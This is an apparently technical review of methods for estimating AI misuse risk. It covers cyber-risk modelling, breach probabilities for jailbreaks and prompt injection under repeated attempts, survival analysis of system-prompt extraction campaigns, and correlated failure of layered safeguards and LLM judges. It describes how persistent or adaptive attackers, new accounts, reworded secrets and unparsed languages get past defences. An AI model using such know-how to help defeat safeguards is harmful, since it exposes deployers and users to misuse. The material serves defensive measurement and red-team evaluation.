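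The team first estimates the risk without AI. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, it assumes there are ten criminal groups of about ten people. Each group makes 200 attacks a year, 6.4% of which succeed, and each success does about $0.8 million of damage. The total is about $102 million a year. Even this baseline depends on poor data. The team assumes that 30% of victims pay a ransom, which is roughly what two of its sources report, but the security company Sophos reports that 56% of victims paid and got their data back.

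It then links the AI's abilities to the factors through two benchmarks, Cybench (hacking-competition puzzles) and BountyBench (real software flaws). Experts estimate the attacker's chance of success at a given step, assuming a particular task is the hardest the AI can reliably solve. Once they have done this for several tasks of increasing difficulty, a new AI's benchmark score can be converted into a risk estimate without asking them again.

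Some of the links are weak. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which matters for fraud and phishing. The team ties ransom size to Cybench because that benchmark includes cryptography puzzles, and good encryption may give criminals more leverage in negotiations. But the team concedes that ransom size is probably not closely related to either benchmark.

### Estimates from experts and language models

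The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine followed the IDEA protocol, in which experts make estimates alone, discuss them as a group and then revise them alone. For each number they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. Each expert had to make 50 such estimates for a single scenario, ransomware against smaller firms, because it covered ten factors at five levels of AI ability.

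For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was prompted to play five invented security experts and estimate AI's effect. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which has both kinds of estimate, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times Claude's.

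Agreement with human experts would be reassuring only if those experts were reliable. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its baseline without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The team also checked whether experts reported more uncertainty when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts held unusual views with no less confidence than the others.

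Murray and colleagues tested whether an expert reviewer would simply accept the numbers presented for approval. They gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of them deliberately falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it is only one person, and a planted error is easier to spot than an honest estimate that is half what it should be.

### The range of the results

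To combine the estimates, a program picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and calculates the risk. Using one expert each time keeps a pessimist's high numbers together. The table shows results for ransomware attacks on smaller firms, from 100,000 draws based on the language model's estimates. "2025 AI" means the best benchmark results the team had found by October 2025, and "benchmark-solving AI" means a system that can reliably do every task in both benchmarks. Each entry gives the most likely value, followed by the 5th and 95th percentiles.

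| Factor | 2025 AI | Benchmark-solving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.70m ($0.28m to $1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m to $1.53m) |
| Total annual risk | $103m ($9m to $1,749m) | $196m ($30m to $2,910m) |

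The uncertainty in total risk at each level of AI ability is far larger than the difference between the levels. For 2025 AI, the 95th percentile of total risk is about 200 times the 5th, while moving to the stronger AI less than doubles the most likely value.

The small gap between $103 million and the baseline of $102 million does not show that AI adds almost nothing, because the baseline is a product of best guesses, whereas $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a much higher mean. The two methods can also give very different success probabilities. Multiplying the most likely values for the nine uncertain steps up to the encryption of the victim's files gives 11%, but the most common result in the simulation is 1.6%. The simulation's figure is lower because it samples each step's full range, which multiplying best guesses ignores. Some ranges extend very low, and one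 low draw is enough to make the whole product small. For running malicious code on the victim's system, for example, the most likely value is 61%, but the 5th percentile is 10%.

2025 AI raised the average risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in two, espionage and ransomware against large firms. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* offers two explanations for the declines. In the language model's reasoning, AI tools would hinder highly skilled attackers. Its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowered the averages even where its best guess had hardly changed. This difference in ranges is a flaw in the method, and it affects comparisons between scenarios as well as the dollar figures.

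The team found no main source of uncertainty, since learning the true value of any one of the four factors would leave much of the uncertainty about total risk in place. The experts disagreed most about quantities, and this disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Their disagreement about probabilities stayed roughly constant. Human estimates also included increasingly extreme losses as the AI improved, but the language model's estimates showed no such pattern.

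These ranges leave out some of the uncertainty. The random draws represent only doubt about the inputs, not luck, such as a year in which several large attacks happen to succeed. The result is therefore a distribution for the average annual loss, not a loss exceedance curve for a particular year. The method also tends to understate rare catastrophes. If evaluators have failed to bring out an AI's full abilities, the estimate for every scenario will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility, if included, would outweigh every other input.

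The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers and recommends using the results for relative comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first. Because the two declines appear unexplained, even those comparisons require checking how the language model produced its ranges.

### Where a breach probability would enter

These risk models assume that attackers have full access to the AI's capabilities, and safeguards could be included by changing that assumption. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* suggests multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted use of those capabilities. The team left this factor out because even leading AI models could still be jailbroken, so determined attackers could get most of what they wanted.

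The factor should apply only to the risk that AI adds. Criminals used ransomware before they had AI and would go on using it if every safeguard were perfect. If q is the probability of access, then

R = R_baseline + q × (R_AI − R_baseline)

Suppose that the risk is $100 million without AI and $300 million with it, and that one attacker in five gets past the safeguards. The risk is then $100 million + 0.2 × $200 million = $140 million. Multiplying the whole $300 million by 0.2 would give $60 million, less than the risk without AI.

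In this formula, q is the chance that an attacker gains lasting access during the year, not the chance of a breach per attempt, such as the 0.5% in the running example. If an equally capable model is available for download, attackers can remove its safeguards themselves, and q is close to 1 however well the developer protects its own system.

A safeguard that delays attackers without stopping them also leaves q near 1, so it would appear worthless here. Clymer and colleagues' measurements suggest that the model could instead count the delay as a reduction in the number of attempts per attacker. A group that loses one month a year to jailbreaking has about 8% less time for attacks.

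## Breach probability over repeated attempts

The chance that an attacker breaches the safeguards depends on how many attempts they can make, so it can't be estimated from a single-attempt success rate alone. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tested harmful requests on which an attack succeeds. ASR@1 is this rate with one attempt per request, and ASR@N is the rate with N attempts per request, counting a request as breached if any attempt succeeds.

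The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ converts the success rate per attempt, p, into the probability of at least one breach in N attempts, but it assumes that p is the same for every request. With the running example's average of 0.5% per attempt, it gives 99.3% for 1,000 attempts. Suppose attacks on half the requests work 1% of the time and attacks on the other half never work. The average is still 0.5%, but after 1,000 attempts at each request, the attacker has breached nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so ASR@1000 is about 50%.

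For a given average success rate per attempt, differences between requests lower ASR@N for any N above 1, because many of the successes fall on easy requests that the attacker has already breached. ASR@1 is the same with or without these differences, so testers who try each request only once can't detect them, however many requests they use.

### Requests of unequal difficulty

Feng, Liu and colleagues describe these differences with a Beta distribution in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026). The Beta distribution covers quantities between 0 and 1. Two parameters, a and b, set its shape, and its mean is a/(a + b). When a is small, many requests have breach probabilities close to zero.

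If a request has success probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of requests that remain unbreached:

1 − ASR@N = ∫ (1 − p)ᴺ × pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ / B(a, b) dp = B(a, b + N) / B(a, b)

B(a, b) is the constant that makes the distribution add up to 1. The N failures only change b to b + N, which is why the integral has a simple answer. Written with the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to fractions, the result is

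ASR@N = 1 − [Γ(a + b) × Γ(b + N)] / [Γ(b) × Γ(a + b + N)]

When N is much larger than b, the ratio Γ(b + N)/Γ(a + b + N) is close to N⁻ᵃ, so

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] × N⁻ᵃ

Each tenfold increase in attempts then multiplies the unbreached share by 10⁻ᵃ. If a is 1, a tenth of the unbreached requests stay unbreached, and if a is 0.4, about 40% do. Risk therefore grows faster with more attempts when a is larger. One passage in the paper reverses this relationship, but the formulas are clear.

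With a = 0.4 and b = 79.6, the mean is 0.4/80, the same 0.5% as in the running example. The results for one request drawn at random are very different from those of the simple formula:

| Attempts at the request | Every request at 0.5% | Beta distribution with mean 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 39% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 86% |

Under this distribution, about 40% of requests have a success probability below 0.1%, and 16% are below 0.01%. An attacker making one of these requests will probably not have succeeded after hundreds of attempts. About one request in six has a probability above 1%, and these easy requests account for more than 60% of first-attempt successes. Reaching a 90% chance of a breach takes about 460 attempts if all requests are equally hard and about 25,000 under the Beta distribution.

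The 99.3% figure is still correct for an attacker who picks a new request at random for every attempt, because each attempt then has a 0.5% chance of a breach regardless of earlier results. Feng and colleagues treat this as a separate case in their appendix. The higher figure is appropriate for a deployer who would be harmed by any breach, such as one that produces an embarrassing screenshot. The lower figure applies when an attacker needs the answer to one particular question.

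The difference also affects the expected yearly loss. Twenty attackers who make 50 attempts each still produce five breaches a year on average. But if each attacker keeps trying one request, only 3.6 attackers are expected to succeed, some more than once. If a second breach of the same request does no new damage, the expected yearly loss is about $660,000 instead of $925,000.

The large-N formula is inaccurate in this example because b is so large. At 100 attempts it gives 9% instead of 28%, and at 10 it gives a negative probability. The exact formula avoids this problem and takes little more computation.

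### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

To find a and b, testers make n attempts at each request and count the successes. The obvious method is to divide each count by n and treat the result as the request's true success probability. But if an attack works once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 90% chance that it will fail in all of 100 attempts, and this method would then class the request as impossible to breach. Feng and colleagues instead choose the a and b that make the observed counts most likely. If request i had kᵢ successes, they maximise the product of

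B(kᵢ + a, n − kᵢ + b) / B(a, b)

over all requests. This is the Beta-Binomial model. It allows for the possibility that a request with no successes is merely hard.

Their preferred prediction, the anchored estimator, starts from the measured ASR@n. By the large-N formula, the unbreached shares at n and N attempts have the same factor Γ(a + b)/Γ(b), which cancels when one is divided by the other:

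ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)ᵃ

The estimator then needs only a and the measured rate, and the measurement corrects some of the error if the Beta distribution fits badly.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. They used three automated attacks, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two graders, making twelve combinations. For each combination they collected 10,000 attempts per request, which gave them a reliable ASR@1000. They then tried to predict this ASR@1000 from 100 of the outcomes per request, drawn at random.

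The anchored estimator was wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. The paper's abstract gives the 1.66 figure, which matches the average of the twelve rows in the results table, but the introduction gives 1.25. A later passage gives 1.8 and 9.4 for the two methods in what appears to be the same setting. The anchored estimator is much more accurate on any of these figures. Most of its errors are underestimates, including the largest, a prediction of 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. A developer relying on it would therefore tend to think the system slightly safer than it is.

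The researchers predicted how many attempts an attack needs to breach 95% of the requests. From 200 attempts per request, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts for three combinations. The actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

The test also showed that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random surface changes to the text had a lower ASR@1 than one that uses a specially trained model, but had overtaken it by the 15th attempt. At 1,000 attempts, the random changes had breached 93% of the requests and the trained attack 75%. The fitted parameters suggest that the trained attack tends to work either nearly always or nearly never on a given request, so repeating it adds little, while the random changes have a modest chance on many requests, so repeating them breaches more. A developer who ranked the attacks on single attempts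 would prioritize the one that breaches fewer requests when repeated.

How testers arrange the attempts can also reverse a ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on the small model Vicuna-7B. The first led by 64% to 32% under the original settings, but the second led by 66% to 16% when each could produce at most five answers per request. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the first attack could run, so the cap on answers may not explain the whole reversal.

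### Where the extrapolation fails

In the running example, given a perfect measurement at 100 attempts, the anchored estimator would predict 71% for 1,000 attempts, while the exact figure is 65%. Feng and colleagues correct for large b by adding b + (a − 1)/2 to both n and N, which removes the error in this example. Their fitted values of b never exceeded about 16, so the uncorrected formula worked well in their tests. A well-protected system is more likely to need the correction because its success rate is low.

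More seriously, the requests' breach probabilities may not follow a Beta distribution. The distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine of the twelve combinations. It also implies that ASR@N approaches 100% as N grows, because no request has a breach probability of exactly zero. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a group of unbreachable requests, which would make ASR@N level off below 100%. A test with 100 attempts per request can hardly distinguish such a group from requests that succeed once in 100,000 attempts, although the two imply very different risks from a persistent attacker.

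*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tried this extension on its own attack data, but the curve fit poorly. The attack succeeded on nearly every attempt for some requests, rarely for a long tail of others, and never in 100 attempts for many. The fitted curve didn't match even the measured rate from which it was meant to extrapolate, so the paper makes no prediction beyond 100 attempts. The paper used a simpler fitting method and a different attack from Feng and colleagues, so this failure doesn't refute their results. But it does show that a developer should check the fit before extrapolating, for example by using the first 20 attempts to predict ASR@100 and comparing the prediction with the measured value.

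Repeated attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as breaches, and these errors are independent, 63% of requests that never receive a harmful answer will appear breached after 100 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2-7B-Chat. With one attempt per request, none of their three graders counted a breach. After 100 attempts per request, a grader that only looked for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as breached, while a language model grading the content counted half. The researchers read the answers informally and estimated the rate at about 42%. Repetition alone therefore probably broke the model's refusals on many requests, but the reported rate was twice as high with the refusal-phrase grader as with the language model grader.

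Feng and colleagues also considered how to divide a limited number of attempts among requests. In their simulation with 10,000 total attempts, the estimate of a was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. More attempts per request help mainly when the tester has run out of requests.

### What developers report

Some developers now publish attack success rates over repeated attempts, mostly for prompt injection. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from tests in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results for two later models. The last column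 shows the simple formula's prediction from the single-attempt rate.

| Model | 1 attempt | Attempts allowed | Reported rate | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

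The reported rate is lower every time, as expected if some scenarios are harder than others. The gap is small when few attempts are likely to succeed and very large at 100 attempts. For Opus 4.5, the unbreached share fell from 66% at 10 attempts to 37% at 100. If it fell by the same proportion again, the success rate at 1,000 attempts would be near 80%, but two data points are a weak basis for a forecast.

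Safeguards reduced the probability of at least one breach in 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 from 78.6% to 57.1%, so a persistent attacker still got through more often than not. In a restricted coding environment, the same model had no breaches in 200 attempts, so a single breach rate can't describe the model in every environment.

VentureBeat compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic showed how attack success rises with more attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score and Google and Meta showed no such results. OpenAI has since released figures for GPT-6 Astra, quoted above from *Exstill*, but they cover only fifteen attempts, and an attacker with a script can make many more.

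### Time to breach

Another way to analyse repeated attacks is to record when the first breach happens. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) did this with an automated attacker that revised its prompts after seeing the replies. Most of the team work for Swept AI, which sells AI testing. The target was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its built-in safety filters off and three secrets in its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions). The attacker made ten attempts per round. The researchers scored leaks from 0 to 1 and called scores of 0.9 or more critical, which in practice meant that all three secrets had leaked.

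After 25 rounds, the system with no defence had leaked everything. None of the defended versions had had a critical leak, although most had leaked something. The researchers then continued each test until a critical leak occurred or it reached round 500.

| Defence | First critical leak | Attempts by the end of that round |
|---|---|---|
| Input checks (fixed patterns and a classifier) | Round 39 | 390 |
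| Rules in the prompt against revealing secrets | Round 49 | 490 |
| Tags marking the user's text as data | Round 84 | 840 |
| System prompt ranked above user input | Round 247 | 2,470 |
| Rules at both ends of the prompt | Round 277 | 2,770 |
| All layers except the output filter | None in 500 rounds | n/a |
| Output filter alone | None in 500 rounds | n/a |
| All layers | None in 500 rounds | n/a |

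Every defence that was used alone and relied on a model's judgement had a critical leak in under 300 rounds. The stack without an output filter also relied on the model and leaked 23 times in 5,000 attempts, but none of those leaks scored above 0.10. Deep and colleagues' own results contradict their claim of complete disclosure "across all nine configurations tested".

The last three rows are censored, the statistical term for a test that ends before the event happens. Their time to breach is more than 500 rounds, and nobody knows how much more. Leaving these tests out would make the defences look weaker than they are, and recording a breach at round 500 would be false. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends, uses the incomplete tests correctly. Its standard tool, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, calculates the probability of no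 breach up to time t as a product over the breach times so far:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/r₁) × (1 − d₂/r₂) × …

At each of these times, d is the number of campaigns breached and r is the number still running just before.

In an invented example of ten campaigns, one breaches the system at attempt 100, four end at attempt 200 because the attackers lose their accounts, and one of the five still running breaches it at attempt 300. The estimate of S(300) is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the estimated breach probability is 28%. Simple counting gives two in ten, or 20%. The 20% describes a system that bans people, while the 28% estimates what would have happened without bans, provided that the banned attackers were no better or worse than the rest.

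Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, apply survival analysis to AI agents asked to carry out harmful tasks. Their automated attacker tried up to ten strategies per task, each over up to ten turns of conversation, and stopped at the first success. They plot survival curves and also add up the share of tasks breached after one strategy, after two, and so on up to ten. If two agents are each breached on 60% of tasks, one always at the first strategy and the other always at the tenth, the totals are 6.0 and 0.6, although both have the same attack success rate within ten strategies (ASR@10). All the unsuccessful tests stopped at the same limit, so simple counting would give the same curves as the Kaplan–Meier method, which makes a difference when unsuccessful tests stop at different points.

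Deep and colleagues have too few campaigns for curves like these. They ran only one long test on most of their defences, and one breach gives only a rough idea of the average time to breach. If the chance of a critical leak were the same in every round, a leak at round 277 would be compatible with an average of anything from about 75 to 11,000 rounds, and a leak at round 39 with about 11 to 1,500. The ranges overlap, so the order of the five defences in the table could easily be due to chance. The case against short tests is stronger, because a defence with an average time of 277 rounds would get through a 25-round test without a critical leak about 91% of the time.

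### What 500 clean rounds can show

If the chance of a breach is the same in every round, 500 rounds without a breach give a 95% upper bound of about 0.6% per round, which can be approximated by dividing 3 by the number of rounds. But rounds within a campaign aren't independent, since each builds on the previous ones, so it is safer to count campaigns. The output filter was not breached in three campaigns of 500 rounds each, which gives a 95% upper bound of 63% on the chance of a breach in the next campaign. Including the three campaigns against the full stack, which contains the same filter and was also not breached, lowers the bound to 39%.

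The paper counts 15,000 attempts in these six campaigns, but six campaigns of 5,000 attempts make 30,000. The number of attempts matters less here than what the researchers could detect. The filter blocks replies that contain text from the system prompt, and the scoring looks for almost the same thing, so the filter was bound to block nearly any leak that would have scored above zero. As Deep and colleagues acknowledge, a secret that the model reworded or disguised could have passed the filter without the scoring detecting it. Their result of zero shows that the filter worked as intended, but it is weak evidence that no secret leaked.

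Other tests that found no breaches have similar limits. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack in 129 browser scenarios, which puts an upper bound of 2.3% on the breach rate if the scenarios are a fair sample of real attacks. Willison (2026) points out that 6,000 failed attempts in a different test do not guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail. The same calculation gives an upper bound of 0.05% per attempt, but only for attackers like those who took part.

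### Attempts that are not alike

The Beta-Binomial model assumes that a request's success probability stays the same from one attempt to the next. Under that assumption, each failure suggests that the request is hard and lowers the estimated chance that the next attempt will succeed. In the running example, that chance falls from 0.5% at the start to 0.22% after 100 failures and 0.04% after 1,000.

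An adaptive attacker can reverse this by learning from the failures. If the chance starts at 0.5% and doubles every 50 attempts, 100 attempts give a 66% chance of a breach instead of 39%. Any such pattern fits the general formula

P(breach within N) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_N)

where hₜ is the chance of a breach at attempt t if all earlier attempts have failed. A simulation can change h after each block.

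Deep and colleagues describe long periods of probing followed by sudden breakthroughs. A constant small chance of success would also produce this pattern, so it doesn't prove that the attacker learned. Their figures for minor leaks are better evidence. With rules at both ends of the prompt, one of the 250 attempts in the 25-round test leaked something (0.4%). Over 277 rounds the rate was 3.8%. At that rate there should have been nine or ten leaks in the short test, so the attacker very probably improved. A model fitted to the first 25 rounds would not have predicted this improvement.

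Rate limits and bans work in the opposite direction by reducing N. Suppose that the system closes an account after ten blocked attempts and that an attacker can open only two more. The attacker gets 30 attempts, and in the Beta version of the running example the breach probability for one request falls from 65% to 12%. Getting each new account also delays the attacker by days. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed number of accounts, which red-team tests without bans don't measure. It also assumes that attackers work alone. If ten people pursue the same request and share what they find, they have 300 attempts between them, and the probability rises to 47%, not counting the effect of anything they learn from each other.

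## When layers fail together

The running example's breach probability of 0.5% comes from multiplying the two classifiers' miss rates, 10% and 5%. This is correct only if attacks that get past the input classifier are no more likely than other attacks to get past the output classifier. A tester can check this only by running the same prompts through both layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish such a test from attacking each layer separately, which can only show that both layers are weak against the same kinds of request.

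Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed control system for high-risk AI models, gives an exact formula for two layers that may be dependent:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the layers' miss rates. The correlation ρ is 0 if the layers fail independently and positive if they tend to miss the same attacks. In the running example, it has these effects:

| Correlation ρ | Joint miss rate | Output classifier's miss rate on attacks that passed the input classifier | Expected loss per attempt |
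|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5% | $925 |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 12% | $2,130 |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 25% | $4,550 |
| 0.69 (maximum) | 5% | 50% | $9,250 |

The square root, 0.065, is 13 times the product of the miss rates, so a correlation as small as 0.08 is enough to double the breach probability.

The joint miss rate can never exceed the better layer's own miss rate, here 5%. It reaches that level when everything the output classifier misses has also got past the input classifier. If p₁ is the smaller miss rate, the correlation is then

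ρ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

which is 0.69 in this example. A correlation of 0.69 may look moderate on a scale that runs to 1, but here it means that the input classifier adds no protection at all.

To simulate two correlated layers, a program can replace the output classifier's overall miss rate of 5% with the rate in the third column of the table. A tester can measure that rate directly by running the output classifier on the attacks that pass the input classifier, which will be about 100 out of 1,000. About five misses among those 100 would support the product rule, and about 25 would suggest a correlation of 0.3.

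With three or more layers, the correlations between pairs no longer determine the joint miss rate, so the modeller also needs to know why the layers fail together.

### Requests that every layer finds hard

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, analysed the same problem in safety-critical programs. Engineers hoped to make such programs more reliable by having several teams write separate versions and deciding each result by a vote among the versions. But the versions may not fail independently, even if the teams work independently.

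Eckhardt and Lee showed that this doesn't follow. They define θ(x) as the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on input x, which *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes as the input's difficulty. For any given input, two independently written versions both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

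The product rule gives the squared average, so it is correct only if every input is equally difficult. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) say the assumption of independent failures is not "tenable" in *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of the later research.

The same mathematics applies to safeguards. Suppose a tenth of attack requests are hard to recognise, and two layers each miss 80% of these and about 2.2% of the rest. Each layer's overall miss rate is 10%, so the product rule gives a joint miss rate of 1%, but the true rate is 0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.022² = 6.4%. Darapaneni and colleagues give a realistic example of a hard request, one in Telugu written in Latin letters, which both an input classifier and an output classifier may fail to parse.

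Mixing different types of attack has a similar effect. In Darapaneni and colleagues' illustrative system, the breach rate is 24% with equal numbers of direct and indirect injections. Averaging each layer's miss rate over both types and then multiplying the averages would give 20%, even though the layers fail independently within each type. The basic simulation avoids this error by drawing the type of attack first, but it still ignores differences in difficulty within a type.

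To include those differences, the program draws a difficulty for each request, then randomly draws a pass or block for each layer, with the difficulty as the probability of a pass. The Beta(a, b) distribution from Feng and colleagues' work on repeated attempts is convenient because the results of two layers that share a difficulty drawn from it have a correlation of 1/(a + b + 1). For a miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.3, a is 0.23 and b is 2.1.

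When the attacker repeats a request, the program has to keep that request's difficulty the same. In the example with the hard tenth, the product rule gives a 63% chance of a breach after 100 attempts. With shared difficulty, the chance is 14% if the attacker repeats one request and 99.9% if the attacker picks a new one at random each time.

These figures assume that repeated attempts at the same request have independent outcomes. But a filter based on fixed text patterns always gives the same result for the same prompt, so an attacker has to reword the request to get a different one. Littlewood and colleagues similarly point out that a program that fails on an input will fail on it again, and that chance only affects which inputs arrive.

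Different requests may be hard for different kinds of layers. The variance in the formula then becomes the covariance between the two layers' difficulties, which is zero if the difficulties are unrelated and negative if each layer tends to do well where the other does badly. So a developer can reduce the joint miss rate by choosing layers with different weaknesses, even if their individual miss rates stay the same.

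### Causes that disable several layers

Layers can also fail together because one event, such as a configuration error that switches off both classifiers, defeats them all. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on such failures, which can cancel the benefit of backup equipment. Eslamimehr lists shared training data, base models, content policies and infrastructure among the things that may make safeguards fail together.

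If the common cause is present with probability γ and the layers are otherwise independent, then

joint miss rate ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × …

where each ε is a layer's miss rate when the cause is absent. The two sides are equal if the cause defeats every layer completely.

Suppose that such a cause is present in 1% of attacks and the running example's overall miss rates are still 10% and 5%. The classifiers then miss 9.1% and 4.0% of the remaining attacks, and the joint miss rate is 1.36% instead of 0.5%. Adding a third layer with a 10% miss rate lowers the joint miss rate only to 1.03% if that layer is vulnerable to the same cause, and no number of such layers can bring it below 1%. If the cause doesn't affect the third layer, the joint miss rate falls to 0.14%, which is why Eslamimehr recommends using different vendors and training data.

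Reliability engineers often describe common causes with a beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that are due to a common cause. For two layers with the same miss rate p,

joint miss rate ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 10% and β = 10%, the formula gives 1% + 0.81%, or about 1.8%, compared with 1% under the product rule. It suits identical backup pumps better than it suits most safeguards. In the running example, the common cause accounts for a tenth of the input classifier's misses and a fifth of the output classifier's, so no single beta factor describes both.

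*Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015), a comparison of ways to model industrial safety systems, uses separate beta factors for failures discovered in different ways. Automatic diagnostics catch some failures while the system is running, scheduled tests catch others, and the rest appear only when the system has to act. A crashed classifier would belong to the first group, while the inability of every classifier to parse a certain language might go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

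The simulation first draws whether the common cause is present. If it is, the attack passes every layer. Otherwise, the
simulation tests the layers independently. In the running example, each attempt has a 1.36% chance of a breach however long the cause lasts, but the chance of at least one breach in 100 attempts depends heavily on that duration. If the simulation draws the cause afresh for each attempt, the chance is 75%. If the cause is an outage that affects 1% of days and the attacker makes all 100 attempts on one day, the chance is 31%.

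Test results from two layers can't show whether they fail together because of shared difficulty or a common cause. The table compares the hard-tenth example to a common-cause model with the same individual and joint miss rates for two layers. In both, every layer misses 10% of attacks.

| Layers | Product rule | Shared difficulty | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
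| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 6.3% |
| 10 | about 0% | 1.1% | 6.3% |

When a developer's two layers fail together, adding a third would help somewhat if the reason is shared difficulty, but hardly at all if it is a common cause that would also defeat the new layer.

### Text patterns and language-model judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards on AI agents miss the same harmful action. An agent can delete a company's database with a single command, so developers add layers that check each proposed action before it runs. Yang tested five such layers on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which were harmful enough that a safeguard should block them.

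One layer, which Yang calls the rule layer, is a set of 174 text patterns. The other four are judges, general-purpose chat models that read the action and assess its risk. One judge is GPT-5.5 and the other three are Claude models. Every layer returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review (refer the action to a human).

The product rule, which multiplies the layers' miss rates, predicted the joint miss rate well for the rule layer with a judge, but badly for two judges. The rule layer missed 13.4% of the harmful actions and one judge missed 10.5%, so the predicted joint miss rate was 1.4%. The measured rate was 1.3%, or 7 of the 560 actions. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, the predicted rate was 1.1%, but the measured rate was 5.2%, or 29 actions.

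These counts treat a referral to a human as a catch. When Yang counted referrals as misses instead, the correlations for the six pairs of judges ranged from 0.33 to 0.60, with a median of 0.43. The four pairs that matched the rule layer with a judge had a median correlation of 0.01, and none of the four was statistically significant.

Text patterns and chat models probably fail on different actions. Using judges from different companies didn't reduce shared failures in the same way. Darapaneni and colleagues warn that layers built from one model family fail together, but a DeepSeek model that Yang added as a fifth judge overlapped with the others about as much as the Claude models overlapped with one another.

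Yang doesn't claim that the rule layer and the judges are independent. Seven joint misses in 560 are compatible with a true rate from 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang also set a stricter test in advance, based on the odds ratio. This ratio is the odds that one layer misses an action the other missed, divided by the odds that it misses an action the other caught. A pair would pass if the data showed that the ratio was between one half and two, and no pair did.

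### Measuring a stack in independent layers

Yang also calculates how many independent layers would produce the same joint miss rate. This number of "multiplication-equivalent layers" is

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). If the layers are independent, n equals the number of layers. For the two judges, g is 10.5%, and n = ln(0.052)/ln(0.105) = 1.32, so the pair is worth about one and a third layers. For the rule layer with a judge, g is 11.9% and n is 2.06.

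The measure has a lower bound because the joint miss rate can't exceed that of the best layer:

n ≥ ln(lowest miss rate) / ln(g)

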